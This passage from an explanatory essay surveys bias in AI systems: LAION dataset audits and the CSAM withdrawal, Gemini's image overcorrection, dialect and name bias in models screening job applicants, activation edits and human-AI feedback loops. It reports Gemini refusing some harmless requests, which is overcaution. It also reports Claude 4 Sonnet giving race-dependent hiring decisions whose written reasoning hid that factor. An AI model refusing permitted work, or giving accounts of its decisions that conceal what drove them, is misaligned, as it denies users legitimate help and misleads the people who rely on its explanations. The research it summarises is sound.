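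LAION's filter for explicit pictures didn't check captions. About 0.24% of the entries that passed it still had captions that the software rated as probably hateful, including descriptions of sexual violence next to inoffensive pictures. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) extended the audit to models trained on the two datasets and found that racist stereotyping, particularly of Black men, was worse in models trained on the larger one.

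Birhane and colleagues stress that they couldn't have done any of this without open data. But the English part of LAION-5B takes up 6.2 terabytes, and they lacked the computing resources to download and examine all the pictures, where the dataset's most serious problem turned out to be.

### Child abuse images and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory research group, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to LAION (2024), the report identified 1,008 working links to known or likely abuse images, about one in six million entries.

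LAION took the dataset offline on December 19. LAION (2023) said that day that it had filtered out illegal content before releasing the dataset. 404 Media reported that public chats showed LAION's leaders had known such material might get in. LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from the press, one day before they were published, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because publicity before the links were removed could have led people to look for them.

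LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images and their web addresses. LAION had already computed hashes for its own pictures in early 2023, to stop people from slipping false ones into the dataset. It compared the two sets and removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. These included the 1,008 from the Stanford report, and LAION thinks that many of the others no longer worked. This method can't catch an abuse image that no organisation has catalogued, so as a precaution LAION also removed about 65 million entries for which both its image filter and the words in the caption suggested a risk. A stricter version leaves out 176 million, including most pornography.

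People who still have the old dataset can delete every entry that is missing from the new one. Comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which of the removed entries are the abuse links, because those links are a tiny fraction of the millions removed.

### The copies that stayed in circulation

Because the dataset was open, Thiel could find the abuse links and LAION could publish a correction that anyone could apply. But everyone who had downloaded the dataset also had the links. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset, including the pictures, had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION could urge these people to delete or clean their copies, but couldn't make them.

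Deleting a link also doesn't change a model that has already learned from the picture. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face about eight months later, but this didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. The cleaned dataset's page on Hugging Face lists models that can't have been trained on it. One is Idefics, which its developers last updated in October 2023, ten months before LAION released the cleaned dataset.

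Thiel argued that LAION should have restricted a dataset like this to research, or at least checked it far more rigorously before making it public. LAION replied that openness is the safest approach because anyone can inspect the data. Openness does make such images easier to find, since a company that scrapes the same web in private could collect them without outsiders ever knowing. Google has confirmed that it used LAION data for the first version of its Imagen model, so a closed model may have the same problem. But the links could have been found without being published. LAION or any closed developer could have compared its images with the organisations' hashes before training or publication, and LAION now recommends that everyone do so. It also asks people who want the cleaned research datasets to state their affiliation and accept conditions, a modest version of the restricted access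 that Seger and colleagues favour.

### Hidden corrections at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tried to correct the bias in its closed generator, DALL·E 2. It rebalanced the training data and in July 2022 announced a technique for making pictures of people more diverse, but it didn't fully explain either measure. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E's images showed workers with a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features. Luccioni and colleagues then found that DALL·E 2's images were less diverse than those from either version of Stable Diffusion.

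Both results could be correct. OpenAI might have changed the system between the two tests, or the technique might have worked differently for different users. Luccioni and colleagues say they couldn't be sure they were using the same model from one day to the next. Bianchi and colleagues' other examples suggest that the correction was narrow. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, DALL·E drew her listening to someone else, but when they replaced "disabled" with "blonde", it drew the woman leading the meeting.

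Google overcorrected for stereotypes in its Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, people who asked Gemini for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others asked for America's founding fathers and got people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a company blog post that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

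The right standard for an audit depends on the request. If a prompt asks only for a doctor, no fact determines what the doctor should look like, so a varied set of doctors is a defensible default. Pictures of German soldiers in 1943 should match the historical record, and a test that rewarded diversity in every picture would have given Gemini a high score for getting them wrong.

Google didn't publish the instructions or training behind the correction. Many outsiders suspected that software was adding words about ethnicity to people's requests, but they couldn't check. If they were right, anyone who read the instructions could have noticed the missing exception for historical subjects before the launch. But Google could switch off pictures of people for every user at once, which nobody could do with Stable Diffusion. It began to restore them with a newer model in August 2024.

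### Audits since 2025

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used AI classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in that training dataset's pictures. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset. The share who looked Black was about one and a half times as high, and the share who looked white was 22% lower.

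The gender labels are more reliable than the ethnicity labels. Two human annotators agreed with each other about ethnicity only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier. The classifier labeled the ethnicity of more than half of the people as unclear.

Girrbach and colleagues also compared the data with Stable Diffusion's output across thousands of words for social roles and traits. They report that the gender balance in the training pictures predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in the models they tested. This figure measures how well a straight line fits the differences between words, such as "nurse" leaning more female than "sailor". It doesn't mean that the data cause 60–70% of the bias in any given picture. It also can't show whether the models amplify the skew in their data, because a model that doubled every skew would still fit a straight line perfectly.

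*Unmasking LAION-5B*, a 2026 audit by Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, shows that removing illegal images did little to reduce the imbalance. They ran two face classifiers on nearly 80,000 faces from a random sample of the cleaned version. One classified 57–61% of the faces as male, and the other over 70%. Both classified 50–60% as white. In both sets of results, women were overrepresented among the young and men among the old, and angry faces were disproportionately male. The multilingual part of the dataset was somewhat more ethnically varied than the English part but had a higher share of men.

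They could download fewer than half of the million or so pictures they tried, so their sample reflects what has survived on the web as well as what LAION collected. Girrbach and colleagues had a September 2022 copy of LAION-400M with over 90% of its pictures. Old copies are therefore better evidence of what the models learned, but keeping them means keeping whatever illegal material they contain. Girrbach and colleagues share their gender and ethnicity labels only on request, since a public database of people sorted by apparent ethnicity could be misused.

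Counting faces misses some stereotypes. *GLEaN* (2026), which presents a method for making bias in image generators visible to the public, found that the bias extends to settings, social identity and perceived emotion. In samples from LAION, nurses appeared as dolls and in sexualised costumes. A generator could draw equal numbers of male and female nurses and still reproduce those associations.

Comparing a model's bias with that of its training data remains difficult even for researchers who have the data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studied how generation settings affect the gender of lawyers in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It measured only the changes from one setting to another, because differences between captions and prompts made the bias in LAION too hard to estimate.

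Girrbach and colleagues chose two 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4, because both were trained on public LAION data. Much of the best evidence on how training data shape an image generator's bias therefore still comes from four-year-old models. Those percentages may not hold for pictures from ChatGPT or Gemini today, and outsiders can't calculate new ones.

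## Hidden prejudice in language models that judge people

Prejudice in a language model can be harder to spot than the stereotype in a generated picture of a nurse. A model may praise African Americans when asked to describe them, yet rate a writer as less intelligent for using African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. Employers already use AI to screen job applicants, so this kind of prejudice could keep people from getting jobs even if the model never produced an offensive word.

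### The same sentence in two dialects

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched-guise test from linguistics. In the original test, people hear recordings in two dialects and judge what each speaker is like. The researchers instead gave language models pairs of written texts, each made up of a real tweet, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation into standard English. Without mentioning race, they placed each text in an unfinished sentence of the form "A person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word.

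The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gives the score for an adjective x as:

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [p(x | dialect version) / p(x | standard version)]

Here p is the probability of the adjective, and the sum runs over all n pairs. In an invented example, a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version of a tweet and 1% after the standard version. The ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69, so this pair raises the score. Probabilities of 0.002% and 0.001% would raise it just as much, so the score can detect a leaning that would almost never show in the model's answers.

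Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs. They also used tweets that didn't match in meaning, because speakers of different dialects tend to write about different things. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups.

GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly to the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts named Black people instead, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models' hidden associations were more negative than any stereotypes in the human studies, including those from 1933. The comparison is loose because people in those studies described a group, while the score measures only the difference between two dialects.

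The researchers tested the models with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with noisy text, and found that a general tendency to score nonstandard writing lower couldn't adequately explain the results.

### Jobs and verdicts

The same method works with occupations in place of adjectives. The models linked speakers of African American English less strongly to jobs in general, and least to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. The strongest links were to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and to music and entertainment. Occupations more strongly linked to the dialect tended to have less prestige, but the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige. The preprint's breakdown by model shows no significant relationship for GPT-3.5, the only model in that analysis that was trained with human feedback, so the finding about prestige comes mainly from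 older models.

To test verdicts, the researchers told the models that a defendant was accused of an unspecified crime and gave them a single tweet as the defendant's statement. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In a second test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, and Hofmann and colleagues don't think models should. The tests show that dialect can change a decision when the models have no other evidence, but not how often it would matter alongside real evidence.

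### What human feedback changed

To see whether post-training helped, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When Black people were mentioned explicitly, GPT-3.5 linked them to significantly more favourable adjectives than GPT-3 did, averaging 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The adjectives it linked to the dialect averaged about −1.0, not significantly different from GPT-3's −1.1. The gap between stated and hidden attitudes was therefore wider in GPT-3.5.

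A likely reason is that human raters can mark down an insult but don't see the probabilities behind an inoffensive answer. Hofmann and colleagues add that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Still, the result comes from comparing two closed models, which may have differed in other ways. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of probing and found that all its models had unfavourable associations with African Americans even when the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans. Post-training may therefore not reliably remove overt prejudice either.

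The prejudice probably came from the web text the models were trained on, some of which mocks the dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections of training text and found the dialect in as little as 0.007% of documents. That figure may be too high, because the search relied on software. Three native speakers checked texts it had picked out of C4, a widely used collection, and found no clear features of the dialect in more than half. Some were only search terms or the names of rappers.

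Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to imitate, but the three checkers hardly agreed on which ones. They have better evidence about the filters developers use to clean training data. Most of the 16 they tested were more likely to keep standard English than African American English. They looked for possible sources of prejudice and didn't test whether changing the data would change a model.

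### The same test on newer models

The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but newer ones show similar prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the writers as less fit to hire, and the difference was significant in 14. The hiring ratings are harder to defend than the tone ratings, which one could defend as an accurate report of how many employers react.

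*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and laziness. When the models rated each tweet alone, the standard version got better ratings on nearly every trait, though the differences were often small. When they saw both versions together, most of the differences grew, and DeepSeek's average effect size rose by about 52%. This matters for hiring because recruiters usually want to compare applicants.

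Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side differences even larger. In the 2024 study, naming the group produced more favourable answers. Kondapally and colleagues present the two results as contrary, but both can be right, because the 2024 prompts named a race and contained no dialect, while theirs named the dialect a tweet was written in. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when prompts named a dialect than when they only used it. Developers may have taught their models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

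### Names on résumés

Hiring audits usually vary the applicant's name instead of the dialect. Researchers put different names on the same résumé and compare the results, as economists have long done to detect discrimination by human employers.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three open-weight models that turn a document into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Software can rank résumés by how closely their embeddings match a job description's. The researchers used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, put a name at the top of each résumé, and selected the closest 10% of résumés for each job. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names beat Black men's names in all 27 tests. These figures count tests,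 so they don't show how much any one applicant would lose.

The result also depended on how common the names were. The White names in the main test were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to match the relative sizes of the two populations. When the researchers chose equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have penalised rare names more than Black names as such. Applicants with rare names would be at a disadvantage either way, but the remedy would be different. All three models build on Mistral 7B, whose weights are public but whose training data aren't, so Wilson and Caliskan counted names in Dolma, an open collection of text, instead.

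In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to give applicants a phone interview. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the names. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted just the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black-named applicant in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of them also favoured women. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, but they tested only one older model.

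Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at only 3 points, but its two answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, and most of those differences cancelled out. It was also one of the models that gave lower ratings to African American English. It could favour an applicant with a Black-sounding name and then mark the same person down for how they write, and an audit based only on names would miss that penalty.

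### How realistic instructions brought bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a simple screening task whose instructions warned the model against bias. Black and White applicants got interviews at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the warnings.

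The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, the opposite of the main result in Wilson and Caliskan's study. They appeared in open-weight models and in closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where Marks works. Removing the diversity language in the text from Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause, made little difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training pushed models past neutral, much as Google overcorrected Gemini's pictures. Testing this would require comparing copies of the same model from before and after post-training.

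The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing about 20 years of experience, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

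### Removing race and gender from a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. As a model processes a résumé, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on simple synthetic texts about people with Black- or White-coded identities, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the difference to get a direction, u, that tracks race, and took the midpoint between the two groups along that direction as a neutral value, b. They did the same for gender.

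While the model runs, the edit moves each activation v to the neutral value along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that White-coded texts average 4 on this measure and Black-coded texts average 2, so b is 3. The edit moves an activation at 4.5 down to 3 and one at 1.8 up to 3, and leaves the part of each activation at right angles to u unchanged. Later steps can no longer use this direction to tell the applicants apart, though traces of race may remain elsewhere.

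In the four open-weight models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was the applicant's college, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. It had some side effects:

| Model | Change on a general knowledge test, in points | Interview rate before the edit | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
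| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The interview rates come from the realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks say they changed mainly because bias was corrected, but that can't fully explain the last row. If two groups of equal size were 12 points apart and the edit brought both to a rate somewhere between them, the overall rate would move by at most 6 points. It rose by 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. An employer would have to recheck its standards after applying the edit.

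*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies a related method to dialect. In its opening example, five of six models favored a standard English continuation of a tweet written in African American English. Adjusting the models' activations reduced this tendency. The paper is about how models continue text, so it's unclear whether the same adjustment would help applicants whom a model is judging.

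### What each level of access allows

These studies needed different amounts of access to the models:

| Access | What it lets outsiders do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Change one detail and compare the decisions | Gao and colleagues; the audit by Karvonen and Marks |
| Probabilities of the next word | Measure leanings too weak to change an answer | Hofmann and colleagues |
| Weights | Edit activations or retrain the model | The edit by Karvonen and Marks |
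| Training data | Look for where a bias came from | Deas and colleagues |

Anyone can audit a closed model if the audit needs only the model's answers, and several of the models in the first row are closed. But answers are a coarse measure. Kondapally and colleagues found that Llama often gave both versions of a tweet similar intelligence scores even though its probabilities differed between the dialects. Such a difference could matter if software used the probabilities to rank applicants.

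The developer of a closed model can supply its probabilities without releasing anything else, but can also withhold them. OpenAI's service didn't provide GPT-4's probabilities for every adjective and occupation, so Hofmann and colleagues had to leave the model out of the comparison with human stereotypes and the analysis of job prestige. They could still include it in the experiment on verdicts, because that required a choice between only two words. Wilson and Caliskan's ranking test would work on a closed model if the developer's service returned embeddings.

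Karvonen and Marks found bias in the closed models but could edit only the open-weight ones, because their edit requires access to the weights. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could try it on their own models. Access to the weights also lets researchers repeat a study later. Anyone who has kept a copy of GPT-2 can run the 2024 tests on it again, but a closed model is available only while its developer offers it.

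Researchers can search training data without using a model, but the results are most informative about models trained on those data. None of these studies could search the training data of GPT-4, or even of Mistral 7B, whose weights are public.

### Would the results hold at a real employer?

None of these audits tested a screening product as an employer used it. Gao and colleagues supplied a job title with each profile but no job description, and Karvonen and Marks usually left out detailed descriptions too. Karvonen and Marks also found that a few lines about a company can create a gap, which is a reason to distrust any single laboratory figure, including their own. The wording of the advert may matter as well. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in adverts. Black personas gave the lowest ratings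 to adverts with coded exclusionary language, while differences between men and women of the same race were negligible. The ratings may be a fair prediction of who would feel unwelcome, so they aren't clear evidence of prejudice.

The products themselves are difficult to test because most are closed. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of AI résumé screening tools for racial or gender bias. Open weights don't solve this, since a company can build a product on an open-weight model and still keep the product's instructions and cut-off scores secret. The harm also depends on whether recruiters follow the model's recommendations.

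Courts and regulators may be able to demand more. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of widely used screening software, must face claims, still unproven, of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. But few laws require such audits, according to *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025).

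### When measures of fairness disagree

Even an auditor with full access has to decide what to measure. Suppose a model rates the standard version of one tweet 4 and the dialect version 2, then does the reverse with the next pair. The average difference is zero, even though the ratings in each pair differ by two points. Kondapally and colleagues calculated both the average difference and the size of the gaps within pairs. When the models rated tweets one at a time, Llama had mostly weak average effects but the largest gaps within pairs of the three models, so it could look like the fairest or the least fair, depending on the measure.

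This also makes it hard to say whether a remedy works. The same researchers retrained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When Llama rated tweets one at a time, the retraining reduced the average difference for half the traits and increased it for others. The paper's summary lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its detailed analysis reports larger average differences for both.

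Treating groups equally isn't enough to make a screening tool good. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower whenever the résumé had a name that signalled race, whether Black, Hispanic or White. Comparing the groups only with each other could miss this penalty. A tool that picked applicants at random would be useless even though it would show no racial gap on average.

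### Who can use the fix, and who could reverse it

Karvonen and Marks published their code, so an employer that runs an open-weight model can add the edit. The employer has to know about the problem first and may have to accept a slightly less capable model. Applicants can't add the edit and usually won't know whether an employer has. A closed developer could apply a similar fix for all its customers at once, as Google did when it switched off Gemini's pictures of people, but outsiders could judge the fix only by the model's answers.

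The same access can make a model more biased. Someone could push activations towards one group instead of a neutral value, or retrain the model on prejudiced decisions. An employer could try to do the same with a closed model by writing biased instructions, but the model might refuse and the developer might see them. Employers can already discriminate without language models, so the marginal risk is mainly that an altered model would do it at scale and supply a plausible reason for each rejection. One applicant could not detect this from a rejection letter, but an auditor with access to the employer's own system might detect it by submitting pairs of matching résumés.

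## How biased output changes the people who use it

Employers that screen applicants with AI often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations that used such tools said they didn't reject anyone without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). That review protects applicants only if reviewers resist the model's bias, and in experiments they mostly adopt it. If their decisions are then used to train the next model, the result is a feedback loop in which a model exaggerates the slight bias in human data, users absorb the exaggerated version, and their judgements become new data.

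### How a slight bias grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. They showed 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in a set were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. That figure fell from 57% in the first quarter of the task to 52% in the rest.

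The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets, half of them sad. It classified 65% as sad. Finally, 50 new people did the task with the model. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Before they worked with the model, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave those initial answers before they saw the model's answer for the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

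The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, with only 63% correct. If answers are random except that 53% are "sad", nothing in the faces predicts them, so a model does best by classifying every set of faces as sad, which matches 53% of the answers. Glickman and Sharot trained a model on labels like these, and it did classify every set as sad. When they used correct labels and switched just enough of them to create the same 3-point bias, the model's bias was also 3 points. Amplification is therefore not automatic, which fits Seshadri and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion added very little skew when the prompts matched its training captions.

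### Learning from a machine and from other people

People also pick up biases from each other, so the researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the model. The people who learned from the first group's answers said "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Two further groups received false information about whether their partner was a person or an AI. Each row of the table describes 50 people:

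| Real source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| Model | Person | 16.8% | 55.3% |
| People | Model | 31.8% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant rise |

People deferred to an answer two to three times as often when they thought it came from an AI. That may have been sensible, since a computer could well be better at averaging 12 faces in half a second. But it means labelling advice as AI-made can make its errors more influential.

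The same mechanism can help people. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots was drifting to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by an average of 25 points raised participants' estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Relative to where participants started, the two effects were equally large, yet participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

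### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the results, although only 44.3% of American financial managers are men of any race. Participants saw six faces, one man and one woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black), and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. After making 100 such choices, they viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and then made another 100 choices.

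They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. Compared with the control group, the pictures raised the share by about 7 percentage points.

Participants knew what the pictures were meant to show and answered the same question just before and just after seeing them, so some may have taken the pictures as a hint about the right answer. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the effect lasts. But 1.5 seconds is close to the average time people spend looking at an image on their phones, and outside a laboratory they may see such pictures for years.

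AI output can also counter people's stereotypes. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose character traits for men and women with help from a simulated AI adviser. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions used to explain the advice. People's gender stereotyping grew when the descriptions reinforced stereotypes and reversed when the descriptions challenged them.

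### Choosing job applicants with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of human review that employers rely on. They had 528 Americans screen applicants for 16 jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to White men and two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth applicant was unqualified, so participants who rejected that applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

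The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. For the moderate level, they copied the preferences of the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited in 2024, and they also tested the same bias in reverse. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
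|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severely biased against White applicants | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. The direction of the bias made no difference, which matters because some audits have found newer models that favour Black names.

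The four real contenders were equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI's recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment therefore can't show whether a recruiter would pass over a clearly better applicant on an AI's advice. Still, many real shortlists contain near-ties, and a tool that breaks thousands of them the same way would have a large effect. Participants came from an online panel, but those with hiring experience were no better at resisting the bias.

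### Writing and talking with a slanted model

A model can also influence opinions when its users only want help with a task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue one side.

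People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and an assistant critical of it had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect, since assisted participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their post shifted towards the assistant's bias. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

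*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without people feeling pressured. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer who agrees with points on both sides of a question could end up with a one-sided essay without feeling that they had compromised their views.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services and could discuss the split with the chatbot. On average, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6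 points and raised education's by 5.0. The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or equality.

Even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on two little-known topics that liberals tend to support, including multifamily housing. It declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a standard political test, so an audit of a model's stated opinions could miss such an effect.

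AI assistance also changes how writers appear to others. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were which. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more demographically privileged when they used AI. If text like this enters a training set, the next model will learn from a distorted picture of who holds which views.

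### When models train on other models' output

The loop can also bypass people's beliefs. AI-made text and pictures are now all over the web, so developers who scrape it train new models partly on the output of old ones. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this closed technical loop from an open social one, in which people or institutions choose what to keep and repeat, and either loop can run without the other.

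Researchers call the technical problem model collapse. A model trained on another model's output tends to lose the rare cases first, because the earlier model produced too few of them. A deliberately harsh invented example shows what this could do to a minority. Suppose women are 30% of the doctors in real text, and each model squares the odds it finds in its training data:

p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

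Here p is the share of women among doctors in the training data and p′ is their share in the model's output. Odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 49, so 30% becomes 15.5%. The first model in the table trains on real text:

| Model | Later models train only on the previous model's output | Later models train on an equal mix of that output and real text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Second | 3.3% | 8.0% |
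| Third | 0.1% | 5.2% |

Women practically disappear in the first case, while their share levels off at about 4% in the second. Real data prevent the collapse but don't undo the bias, because every model still amplifies the imbalance in the data it is given.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that variety shrinks towards nothing if each generation of a model is trained only on synthetic samples. It also cites an argument that speakers of less common languages and marginalised communities may suffer earlier, because they are already rare in the data. Several studies summarised in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) found that keeping the old training data and adding new material to it prevents complete collapse. Developers don't throw away all their human-written text, so complete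 collapse is unlikely.

However, bias may grow well before anything else looks wrong. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly trained language models on synthetic text, using a dataset of short biographies. Gaps between demographic groups widened even as the models got better at predicting text, so a developer who tracked only general performance would have missed the problem. The effect was strongest when models trained on their own output.

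### How much of the loop researchers have tested

Glickman and Sharot came closest to testing the full loop, but they stopped after one pass, without training a second model on the answers of the people the first had biased. Jakesch and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' posts either, and the work on model collapse doesn't include human participants. The evidence for each link is fairly good, but the claim that bias keeps growing from round to round rests mostly on simulation and inference.

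Several things could slow the loop down. Participants in the face task became less biased with practice when they worked alone, and people outside an experiment also hear from friends, colleagues and other media. Developers filter their data and sometimes deliberately correct a bias, or even overcorrect it. But the loop can do harm without growing forever, since a single pass turned a 3-point error into an 11-point one.

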